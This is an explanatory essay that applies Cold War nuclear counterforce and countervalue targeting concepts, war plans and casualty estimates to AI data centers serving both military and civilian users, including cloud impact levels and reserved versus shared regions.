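# AI data centers as both military and civilian targets: counterforce, countervalue and escalation

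## What are counterforce and countervalue targets, and why does the difference matter?

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that store data and run software for their owner or for paying customers. Some of the largest train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, which a government may want for its armed forces. The same site can also process a country's card payments and bank transfers. A state that is at war, or close to it, might consider destroying such a site. Nuclear strategists have long sorted targets into counterforce targets, which are part of the enemy's armed strength, and countervalue targets, which are part of the life of the enemy's society. A data center that serves both the armed forces and civilians belongs to both categories, and nobody designed them with that case in mind.

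Counterforce targeting aims at an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and their command, to reduce its ability to fight. The textbook example is a missile silo, a hardened underground shaft that holds one long-range missile. Countervalue targeting aims at what the opponent's society values, such as its people, its economy and its cities (the textbook example), in order to punish or coerce. Destroying a silo removes a weapon that might have killed the attacker's own people, but destroying a city removes few weapons or none, so the attacker must have another purpose.

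A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to remove the opponent's ability to strike or strike back. A second strike is the retaliation a state can still deliver after being attacked. Much of the nuclear debate of the 1960s was about whether any disarming strike could be thorough enough to prevent a second strike.

Even then, real targets did not fit neatly into the two categories. In his *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, General Lyman Lemnitzer warned US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that American forces would struggle to hit Soviet military strength without significantly affecting the population.

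### What the distinction does

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of military force. A state can use what he called brute force to seize, hold or disarm by strength alone, whatever the enemy wants. It can also hurt people, which gains nothing directly and, apart from sport or revenge, serves only to change what someone decides to do. Brute force succeeds through use, but the power to hurt works best when a state holds it in reserve, because the victim has to believe that more pain is coming and that giving in will prevent it.

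Counterforce strikes mostly rely on brute force, and countervalue strikes on the power to hurt, so they succeed under different conditions. A strike on a silo can work even if the enemy never understands why it happened. Coercion works only if the enemy knows what the attacker wants, can still comply, and has something left to lose.

For that reason, a city is worth more to an attacker intact than in ruins. Schelling makes this argument in a later chapter of the book, which Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) quotes at length. If an attacker could destroy a city just as easily tomorrow, and destroying it today would barely change the enemy's military strength, then destroying it today gives up the main threat that might bring the enemy to terms. Intact cities serve as hostages, and while those cities survive, both sides have a reason to stop fighting.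 Schelling found the same advice in Thucydides, where King Archidamus of Sparta recommends treating the enemy's untouched land as a hostage and sparing it as long as possible.

Pentagon estimates give a sense of how many lives this restraint could save. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on forces for fiscal years 1968 to 1972 estimated that a Soviet attack on both military sites and cities in 1971 would kill 30 to 45 percent of Americans. If the Soviet Union held back from the cities, 3 to 5 percent would die, and it would keep enough weapons in reserve to kill 18 to 19 percent. The United States had about 200 million people at the time, so even an attack that held back from the cities would kill six to ten million.

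The choice of targets also signals the attacker's aims. A government whose missile fields are destroyed but whose cities are spared can infer that the attacker wanted to disarm it and may be open to a deal. Schelling described this as tacit bargaining, in which each side infers the other's aims from what it conspicuously hits and avoids.

This is probably the weakest of the benefits. Schelling acknowledged that a campaign against military targets would be noisy, would tend to break the enemy's chain of command, and would look ambiguous to the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), an internal digest of McNamara's statements, raises the same doubt about the United States. It reports finding no explanation in the record of how the United States would tell a Soviet attack on American bases from one on American cities.

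### From sparing cities to assured destruction

Schelling was commenting on a policy that McNamara had announced four years earlier, in a commencement address at the University of Michigan on June 16, 1962. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) said that the United States should approach a general nuclear war, as far as feasible, much as it had approached conventional wars, with the principal objective being "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population." The alliance would meanwhile hold back enough striking power, even after a massive surprise attack, to destroy the enemy's society if driven to it. A Soviet leader who understood this would have every reason to leave American cities alone.

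Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had been developing the idea for months. In February 1962, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff recorded, he told the American Bar Association that surviving forces could serve as a "bargaining weapon" to end a war on favorable terms. In May he told NATO ministers in Athens that aiming only at cities, or at a mixture of civil and military targets, had serious limitations for both deterrence and fighting a war.

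Schelling insisted that "counterforce" and "no cities", both names people used for the Ann Arbor policy, were separate ideas. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons so that the enemy cannot use them, while "no cities" means sparing the enemy's cities so that they can still be threatened. Each policy needs its own justification, and the two can conflict, because an enemy that is losing missiles by the hour, and with them its power to threaten cities, may decide to fire the rest while it still can.

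McNamara's planning shows how much the counterforce half relied on Soviet restraint. In a December 1964 Department of Defense memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he wrote that American missiles would do most to limit damage if the Soviets delayed attacking American cities for an hour or more. Bombers would help only if the delay lasted eight hours or more.

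Few people liked the speech. According to Schelling, peace movements accused McNamara of trying to make war acceptable, while military hard-liners accused him of making it look soft to the Soviets. The French suspected the doctrine was designed to discredit their independent nuclear force. Analysts pointed out that the policy made sense only for the stronger side but depended on the weaker side to reciprocate, a subtler objection that I think is harder to answer. No Soviet response was known by 1966, and the Joint Chiefs' staff concluded that year that McNamara had "outwardly fallen back" from the strategy.

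Assured destruction took its place. McNamara (1967), in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, defined it as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. This is a countervalue standard because it judges a nuclear force by its ability to destroy an aggressor's society.

McNamara's threshold for "unacceptable" damage changed. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, written in 1963 by budget director Kermit Gordon, quoted McNamara's test at the time as the ability to destroy, in a second strike, 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million deaths), half of industrial capacity, and the government and its military controls. A year later, in the Department of Defense memorandum, McNamara thought it reasonable to assume that losing 25 percent of the population (55 million people) and more than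 two-thirds of industry would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society.

Two officials from McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, later published a standard of killing 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroying 50 percent of industry. They described it as a judgment that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. An *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian reproduces the arithmetic behind it. One hundred delivered warheads of one megaton each (equal to a million tons of TNT) would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would raise those shares to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, each additional warhead would add less and less damage.

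The standard was largely a tool for deciding how many weapons to buy. Gordon used it to argue that the Minuteman missile program should be slowed because, under expected conditions, American forces could meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles.

### Why a secure second strike makes disarming futile

A planner can learn little about deterrence by counting each side's weapons. Albert Wohlstetter made this point in 1958 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for RAND, an American research institute. One outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. To deter an attack, a state must be able to strike back after suffering one.

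McNamara's figures from 1967 illustrate what that requires of an attacker. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, and McNamara estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. By these figures, a Soviet strike that eliminated 80 percent of the weapons would leave about 440, and one that eliminated 95 percent would leave about 110. The Systems Analysis Office estimated that if 100 of those got through, they would kill roughly 37 million people. Soviet planners could not count on eliminating 95 percent, because the United States had 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, most of which were under the sea at any given moment.

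A US first strike would not have disarmed the Soviet Union either. In his draft memorandum for fiscal 1968 to 1972, McNamara estimated that if the United States struck first in 1971, the Soviet reply would still kill 28 percent of Americans, compared with 30 to 45 percent if the Soviets struck first at both bases and cities. Striking first might therefore have saved many lives, which helps explain why counterforce planning survived the change of standard.

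Defending the population would not solve the problem either. In 1964 McNamara had calculated that if the United States tried to protect 80 percent or more of its people, the Soviets could offset the defenses by adding missiles, at substantially lower cost. He came to find it somewhat reassuring that the Soviet Union protected its own missiles, because a government that expects its weapons to survive is under less pressure to fire them early in a crisis.

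### Compute, workloads and cloud regions

Applying the nuclear categories to data centers requires a few computing terms. Compute means the chips that run AI systems, along with the buildings and power that serve them. Training builds an AI model, and inference runs the finished model for users. A workload is a single computing job or service in a data center, such as a payment system or a training run. Cloud companies rent out their machines by region, a group of data centers in one area, and customers usually pick the nearest region to keep delays short (The Intercept, 2026). Most regions are open to any customer, but Microsoft reserves two for the US Department of Defense, and Amazon also offers regions that only the department can use.

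It may be more useful to classify workloads as counterforce or countervalue targets than to classify buildings. A missile silo does one job for its whole life, but a data center's operators can change what it runs from one month to the next. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) similarly frames its policy question as which assets and workloads can be located in which countries, and under what conditions.

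### Function, effect and intent

Saying that a target "is" counterforce or countervalue runs together three tests, which are worth pulling apart.

The test of function is whether the target does military work, civilian work or some of each. The test of effect is what destroying the target takes away, and from whom. The test of intent is whether the attacker was trying to weaken an enemy's forces or to hurt a society until its government gives way.

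For a silo or a city, the target's function, the effect of destroying it and the attacker's intent usually lead to the same classification. A silo's function is to launch a missile, destroying it deprives the enemy of that missile, and an attacker has little other reason to hit it. But even with such plain targets, the intent can differ from what the function and effect suggest. Schelling used the example of the battle of Verdun in 1916, where the same soldiers and shells could have served either of two purposes. The offensive was brute force if the Germans meant to eliminate French infantry as a military obstacle, but coercion if they meant to make the deaths of so many sons and husbands so unbearable that France would welcome surrender.

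The effect of an attack can also depend on who experiences it. Schelling noted that the German bombs of 1940 were pure violence to the Londoners they fell on, but for Churchill, whom a few casualties would not coerce, they reduced efficiency by making people late for work.

A mixed-use data center, one that serves both military or strategic AI work and civilian users, can produce conflicting answers on all three tests. Its function depends on the workload considered. For example, a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran, which a strike hit on March 11, 2026, was a bank's facility that also held military salary data, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

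A strike on a data center may mostly affect people with no connection to its military workload. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes how a fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations on October 20, 2025. The fault was not an attack, so civilians were harmed without anyone intending it.

Intent is the hardest to establish from outside. One attacker might want only to stop a training run and regard the disruption to payments as an unfortunate side effect. Another might care only about stopping the payments, or threatening to stop them. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes this kind of threat in language close to Schelling's, saying that data centers "can be held hostage". Both attackers could order the same strike on the same building, and at first the government that was hit would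 know mainly that its banks were down.

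## Did nuclear planners ever keep the two kinds of target apart?

Cold War planners faced a milder version of the problem that a mixed-use data center poses. Ports, arms factories, command posts and ministries fell somewhere between missile silos and cities as targets, and many of them were in the middle of towns. American planners never settled on one way of sorting them. Their first integrated war plan put every target on a single list, and their successors spent the next twenty years dividing it up.

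### Categories between the silo and the city

In its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (June 1956), the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American long-range bomber force, listed the targets it would need to destroy in a war in 1959. It put Soviet air power first. This category included air bases and bomb stockpiles, but also government control centers and the factories that directly supported the air force. After defeating Soviet air power, the bombers would attack whatever else helped the Soviet bloc make war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, found that the plan for this later stage explicitly made "population" a target in every city, including Moscow and Beijing.

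Four years later the Pentagon combined its commands' strike plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. A military study group had compared retaliating against mainly military targets, mainly urban and industrial targets, or an "optimum mix" of both. The group saw shortcomings in the first two options but no major ones in the mix, which President Eisenhower approved in February 1960.

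*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) records President Kennedy's September 1961 briefing on the plan. Planners had cut more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations and covered them with 1,060 aim points, each taking in three or four installations on average. Barracks and factories were on the same list, so one bomb could count against both. Kennedy had 14 options, but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to get ready. He could order that no weapon strike a city directly, but the briefers warned that carrying out only part of the plan meant "grave risks" because nobody could rework it quickly once the order had gone out. Planners estimated that the plan would kill 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

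McNamara said publicly at Ann Arbor that he wanted alternatives to attacking cities. In response, the planning staff built the next edition of the war plan around five alternative strikes, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. Planners got more detailed categories in April 1974, when Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger signed his office's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons*. Schlesinger wanted a range of attacks, from limited strikes in a regional war to "major attack options" against the whole Soviet or Chinese target system. For the largest attacks, he asked planners to do moderate damage to about 70 percent of each country's "war-supporting economic base". They also had to aim at least one weapon at an industrial facility in each of the 250 most economically important Soviet urban areas, and in 125 Chinese ones.

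Schlesinger's stated reason was to keep the enemy weak after the war and slow its recovery. Planners were trying to determine which side would be stronger once the fighting stopped, and that purpose fits neither counterforce nor countervalue very well. Bombing a steelworks doesn't stop a missile already in its silo, so it hardly disarms the enemy, and a steelworks can't serve as a hostage once it has been destroyed.

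President Carter divided industry differently in July 1980. His order, known as PD-59 and printed in full in the Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, treated factories that gave immediate support to military operations as military targets, along with nuclear forces, command posts and other troops. It put general industry in a separate group with the system of political control, and a president could attack that group at once or hold off for a long time. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) notes that Carter also dropped postwar recovery as a priority. A planner could apply his rule to most factories by asking what they made and who would need it that month.

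### Military targets inside Moscow and other cities

Sorting targets by purpose did not protect civilians who lived next to a purely military target. In this overlap by location, the neighbors have no part in the target's work but die because blast, fire and fallout spread. Hydrogen bombs made the problem much worse from the mid-1950s on. The historian William Burr (2023) explains that they were "area weapons" that could destroy a large city, or an equally large area around a military base.

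Moscow was the hardest place to separate military from civilian targets, because it was the seat of the Soviet government and was ringed by underground command bunkers. Leningrad housed the headquarters of the Baltic fleet, and Vladivostok was a home port for missile submarines. American cities were almost as hard to separate from military targets. Airports near Chicago, Milwaukee, Phoenix and Salt Lake City housed Air Force tankers that would refuel bombers on their way to the Soviet Union.

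Schlesinger's guidance addressed this with a numerical rule. Planners could mark an attack option as excluding "urban" targets, which were those in a city of 100,000 people or more, or "collocated" with one. A target was collocated if attacking it would do moderate damage to at least 10 percent of the city's residential floor space. Planners could make exceptions where the rule would badly weaken the attack.

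A separate provision for Moscow and Beijing let a president spare the centers of government, the national military command, and the sensors that would show Soviet or Chinese leaders what kind of attack was under way. Schlesinger wanted those leaders alive and informed in a limited war so they could control their forces and negotiate an end to it, but he wanted them killed in an all-out war.

The two aims were hard to reconcile. The option for neutralizing the Soviet nuclear threat to the United States included national command centers among its typical targets but prohibited urban ones. A command post in central Moscow was therefore a typical target by function, but it was off limits because it was in a city.

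### How many civilians would a strike on forces have killed?

In March 1974, Schlesinger defended limited options before a Senate subcommittee and cited 15,000 to 25,000 casualties from a limited attack on military targets. He never explained the source of those figures. In September he returned with much higher Pentagon estimates. A panel of outside experts objected that the Pentagon had modeled attacks ill-suited to destroying many missiles and had assumed that city dwellers would find shelters stocked for 30 days. The Pentagon recalculated, and the estimates rose again. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) recount this history in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* before giving their own estimate, the first made with tools of this kind outside government, where most such work was classified.

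*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, surveyed the government's studies. In 1988, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and his co-authors extended their earlier calculations to the Soviet Union in "Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks," published in *Scientific American*.

| Estimate | Targets | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger, September 1974 | US missile silos | about 1 million |
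| Schlesinger, September 1974 | US bomber bases | about 500,000 |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | US silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 3.2 to 16.3 million |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | US silos | 2 to 20 million |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | US silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 2 to 22 million |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | 1,215 US nuclear bases, silos and command sites | 13 to 34 million |
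| Scientific American, 1988 | The same number of US sites | 12 to 27 million |
| Scientific American, 1988 | 1,740 Soviet sites | 15 to 32 million |

Most of the spread within the 1979 figures comes from different assumptions about shelter. A shelter's protection factor is the number by which it divides the outdoor dose of radiation. If Americans had only the protection of ordinary daily life, a factor of about 3, an attack on silos and bases would kill 22 million. It would kill 2 million if everyone reached shelters with a factor of at least 25. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it more reasonable to assume that people would use whatever shelters already existed nearby, which gave 14 million deaths, and considered totals below 8 to 10 million quite optimistic.

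The height of the explosion matters almost as much. A bomb that bursts high in the air produces negligible fallout, while one whose fireball touches the ground sucks up soil and drops it downwind as radioactive dust. Silos are so strong that an attacker has good reason to choose the ground burst. So the harder an attacker tries to disarm its enemy, the more civilians it is likely to kill. Sidney Drell and von Hippel concluded in *Limited Nuclear War* in 1976 that a strike could not badly damage American forces without killing a great many people.

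The 1986 estimate is higher partly because it covers more kinds of target, such as command posts, weapon depots and radio transmitters. Its upper end also depends on Theodore Postol's theory that a megaton explosion would start a single huge fire from which people could not escape. Government estimates usually applied the death rates at Hiroshima for a given blast pressure to much larger bombs. Daugherty and colleagues found that, for megaton bombs, assuming such a fire instead raised the estimated deaths from blast and burns by a factor of 1.5 to 4. They also allowed for the possibility that a smaller dose of radiation would kill.

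These physicists were arguing against counterforce weapons, and nobody could test the fire theory at full scale. But their lowest estimate, which used assumptions close to the Pentagon's own, was still 13 million deaths. It is hard to see how a large strike on American nuclear forces, of the kind planners had in mind, could have avoided killing millions.

### Was the distinction mostly for show?

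Critics could conclude that governments distinguished counterforce from countervalue mostly in speeches, and that the distinction made little difference to what their bombs would destroy. General Lemnitzer, who gave McNamara a similar warning, came close to saying so in 1961 when he told Kennedy that "limiting attack to military targets has little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure."

Daugherty and colleagues ran a similar test, estimating the deaths if the same one-megaton bombs hit each of three sets of about 100 American targets. One set was the centers of the largest urban areas, another was the most important arms factories, and the last was a selection of nuclear bases and command sites. Choosing factories over city centers did not greatly reduce the deaths, since most of the factories were in big cities. The later article estimated that attacking the factories alone would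 kill 11 to 29 million people. Even an attack on the nuclear sites could kill more than 10 million.

Schlesinger's guidance disclaimed any intent to target civilians as such and kept housing off the list of objectives, but it accepted that attacks on industry might do "substantial damage" to homes and people. At a White House meeting in April 1979, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to their population was what really deterred Soviet leaders, while Defense Secretary Harold Brown disagreed. The National Security Archive notes that everyone there understood that targeting industry would harm civilians.

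Schlesinger's floor-space rule and Carter's instruction to limit damage to cities were in secret documents that neither man expected the public to read, which suggests that the distinction between military and civilian targets was not just for show. The estimates also suggest that the choice of targets greatly affected the number of deaths. In the government studies, a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces would kill up to 11 percent of the population if nobody evacuated beforehand. Adding other military targets and the economy raised that to between 35 and 77 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that deliberately targeting the population as well, with all else equal, would kill another 20 to 30 million people on each side.

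The death toll also depended on the choice of weapons. In an attack on silos alone, two 550-kiloton airbursts over each silo would have killed about 1 percent of Americans, while two three-megaton ground bursts on each would have killed 10 percent. An attacker who wanted to kill fewer people could have chosen the airbursts, but would have destroyed fewer silos.

The reply explains what planners intended better than what survivors would have noticed. A government that had just lost ten million people could not have known that the attacker had meant to spare its apartment blocks. The secret guidance that protected residential floor space also called for a weapon on each of 250 Soviet cities if the war escalated far enough. Planners did keep the two kinds of target apart on paper, and they might have done so in practice in small or carefully designed attacks.

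### Oil, electricity and overlap by function

All of those deaths came from being near a target. Overlap by function instead harms people who depend on the target, wherever they live.

When the Office of Technology Assessment studied hypothetical attacks on oil refineries, similar damage to each superpower's refining capacity came with very different death tolls. Each side used ten missiles against the other's refineries. The Soviet attack destroyed 64 percent of American refining capacity and killed about 5 million people. The American attack destroyed 73 percent of Soviet capacity but killed only about 1 million, largely because Soviet refineries were farther from housing and the American warheads were smaller. Farms would still lose their fuel supply, and the analysts thought some Soviet factory workers might end up doing the work of idle tractors.

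Electricity is the closest precedent for computing, since the same network supplies radar stations, arms plants, hospitals and water pumps. Griffith's *Strategic Attack* covers air attacks on electric power in Germany and Japan during the Second World War, in the Korean and Vietnam wars, and in Iraq in 1991.

In Iraq, a US-led coalition bombed power plants and switching stations from the start of the air campaign. Its military aim was to cut power to air defenses, command networks and weapons factories, and some planners also hoped to put pressure on Saddam Hussein's government. The bombing soon knocked out most of the country's generating capacity. It was accurate by historical standards. Holland's *Fighting with Conscience* puts civilian deaths in Baghdad at about 3,000 and calls that the lowest toll from the bombing of a major city in modern war.

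Although the strikes were accurate, the loss of power caused pumping stations and sewage works to fail. Hospitals struggled, and waterborne disease spread in the months after the war. Estimates of the resulting deaths vary widely, and nobody can cleanly separate them from deaths caused by sanctions and the uprisings that followed.

It is also unclear whether the attacks achieved their military purpose. Iraqi air defenses collapsed, but coalition aircraft were bombing and jamming them directly at the same time, and important military sites had their own generators. Hussein stayed in power, and his army left Kuwait only after a ground offensive began.

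NATO tried a gentler method against Serbia in 1999, during its campaign to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. In early May its aircraft used weapons that shorted out the grid without destroying power stations, briefly cutting power to most of Serbia. Later that month NATO switched to explosive bombs, which caused longer outages and interrupted Belgrade's water supply. Officials said they were disrupting military command and air defense. But on May 25 NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, told reporters that if President Slobodan Milošević wanted his people to have water and electricity, he had only to accept NATO's conditions. That is coercion by Schelling's definition, regardless of how the strikes affected Serbia's air defense.

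Milošević gave in about nine days later, so Serbia looks like the better case for attacking a grid, though still a weak one. Russia had stopped backing him, NATO was openly discussing a ground invasion, and NATO was bombing much else besides power lines, so the blackouts may have contributed a lot or very little. More generally, Barlow argued in *Strategic Paralysis* that looking for one target whose loss will bring down a whole country is often futile, because societies adapt and make up for what they lose. Armies adapt too, and they usually have first claim on spare generators. In both Iraq and Serbia, the armed forces could probably replace the lost power more easily than the households and waterworks on the same grid.

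When military and civilian targets are close together, governments can reduce the overlap, though they seldom did. A state can build its silos far from cities or move a headquarters out of the capital, and an attacker can use a smaller or more accurate weapon. Some separation is also possible on a power grid, where a military base may have its own line or generators. But if a payment system and a military AI model run on the same processors, even a perfectly accurate missile stops both. Only the operator can separate them, by moving one to other machines before the attack.

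## Why is a data center both a source of AI power and part of the civilian economy?

AI developers, banks and armed forces often rent computing power from the same few cloud companies. Military and civilian work sometimes runs on the same machines, though less often than some accounts of the 2026 attacks suggest.

### AI development and military use

The AI industry measures data centers by the power they draw. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

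Only part of that compute develops new models. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and training and inference for its users. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted a larger share to development that year, spending about $4.1 billion on compute for training and $2.7 billion on inference.

Most of the compute used for development goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development compute at three companies, which matched its earlier finding for OpenAI. An attacker would therefore usually be wrong to assume that a training campus is devoted to one decisive run. Some inference also counts as development, because developers use finished models to help build the next ones. Brookings accordingly groups "inference for research" with training when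 it describes frontier sites.

Armed forces mostly need inference. The US military reportedly used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats computing power as a warfighting resource (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*).

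Some analysts use compute as a measure of national strength. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose rating a country's AI power by its total computing capacity and the number of recent-generation frontier models it has. In their model, a country can gain ground by degrading a rival's chips, electricity or water supply. But they assume, without trying to prove, that AI becomes an instrument of national power. The model therefore mainly explains why a government that already believes this might see a data center as a military target.

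The Pentagon buys most of its cloud computing through shared contracts with commercial providers. The current contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, is worth $9 billion and uses the four largest American cloud companies, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, reports that the new contract will cover every classification level from unclassified to top secret, and that any very large American commercial cloud provider can compete.

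### Reserved regions and shared ones

The sensitivity of military data largely determines where it can be stored and processed. The Pentagon assigns cloud work an "impact level". Level 2 mostly covers information cleared for public release, levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that still needs protection, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

Classified work runs on separate machines. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* shows that Google's level 6 authorization applies to a product with no connection to the public internet. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, the last of which handles sensitive but unclassified government work. All three are physically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud, according to heise online's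 *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. But separate machines can still share a site with commercial ones. Google told The Intercept that even work with top secret military data can run inside data centers it manages.

At levels 4 and 5, military work can share data centers with other customers' work much more. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* explains that Google hosts this military work in its ordinary public-cloud data centers and keeps it separate through software, encryption and staff restrictions. The approved services include tools for training AI models. In *Additional IL5 services available for the DoD with Google Assured Workloads*, Google product manager Sembower (2023) told military customers that they could use any of the company's US regions, including one of the world's largest public machine-learning hubs.

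Microsoft runs two regions reserved for the military and three that federal, state and local agencies share. In 2024, Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government* advised military customers to put new level 5 work in the shared regions. These offered 150 approved services, compared with 60 in the reserved ones, which gives the military a practical reason to share. Some of the data the military stores there has little to do with fighting, since level 4 data can include health records.

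Kahn wrote that the boundary between commercial cloud computing and military operations "has largely vanished". That fits Google's unclassified services fairly well, but it overstates how much commercial computing is mixed with classified work, which presumably includes most targeting and war planning. Google Cloud lists only its US regions as suitable for Pentagon work at levels 2 to 5, so an attacker would be unlikely to find such work in a Google region abroad. The Intercept notes that Amazon and Google also provide cloud services to Israel's civilian agencies and its Ministry of Defense under a contract called Project Nimbus.

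### What civilians would lose

Banks, payment companies and delivery apps run on commercial clouds, and many businesses keep their backups there. Amazon also counts more than 11,000 government agencies among its cloud customers, and Microsoft's shared government regions serve states, towns and tribal authorities. Among AI companies, OpenAI alone has around one billion users.

Those users don't all depend on AI the way they depend on their bank. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing fast, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on productivity was still small. A modest building that runs a payment system may therefore matter more to daily life than a giant campus that runs a chatbot. A conventional data center might draw about 20 megawatts, or 2 percent of a gigawatt,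 according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Investment is the easiest part of the economic side to measure. The United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and their computers and communications equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the recent boom's effect on the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't add to American GDP. Furman estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom.

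These figures are a poor guide to the economic damage an attack would do. Furman measured the effect of building data centers and left out productivity gains from using them. A long failure of the payment system could do far more damage than 0.3 percent of GDP suggests, because shops and employers would have trouble doing business. Furman also warns that his answer comes from a single model.

The stock market half of Furman's estimate may be more relevant to coercion. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In his simulation, if the data center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year. An attack that frightened investors could cause some of that loss even if every online service kept running, and the people who lost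 money might live far from the site.

For comparison, the Pentagon would spend about $2.2 billion a year on its next cloud contract if it spent the full $21.6 billion. The American military is a small customer of this industry, though some of what it runs in data centers may be very important to it.

### Four kinds of facility

The table sorts data centers by their main use. The ratings are rough, and a real site could differ from others of its kind.

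| Facility | Military value | Civilian value | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | Possibly high, but delayed until someone puts the new model to military use | Low at first if it serves no customers, though owners and investors would lose a great deal | Buildings, power supply and cooling, but not which model is in training |
| Shared cloud region | Low to moderate, depending on which agencies rent space | High, because banks, shops and public services may all depend on it | Often the general location and the services on offer, but not what customers run |
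| Reserved military region | High, though some of the work is routine administration | Low | Sometimes a region's name and rough location, while some companies keep even the location secret |
| Site doing several jobs | Anything from negligible to high | Often high | Total size, but not how the operator divides it |

A Modern War Institute article describes data centers as looking like nondescript warehouses from the outside. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that a rack of current AI chips can draw well over 100 kilowatts, while a traditional rack often drew 5 to 10. A large AI campus therefore needs its own substations and high-voltage connections, which are hard to hide. This equipment partly reveals an AI site, but it looks the same whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

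Careful outsiders can estimate a data center's computing power and sometimes infer who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus had computing power equal to 470,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, at the end of 2025. Epoch inferred who was using it from widespread reports that Amazon had built the campus for Anthropic. It was less sure about a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, for which it had a claim from at least one industry analyst. This evidence would not show what either site was doing on a particular day.

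Even a data center's operator may not know how customers are using it. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud.

### How a site's role can change unseen

The same AI chips can train models or run them, and the operator can switch between the two with software. OpenAI shifted its fleet from mostly research and training in 2024 to a roughly even split between that work and running models in 2025. The tenant can also change. SpaceX now rents part of its AI computing capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

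Google has also made the separation between government and commercial customers adjustable. Google Cloud says it can add capabilities to a government "community", or remove them, by changing the configuration, without having to build anything.

This flexibility has limits. Classified work needs approved facilities, and most business software runs on ordinary processors that are poorly suited to training large models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run some developers' models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch notes that a developer may be unable to take those chips back for research. The easiest switch is between commercial inference and training, which makes the site hard to classify because inference looks civilian and training may look strategic.

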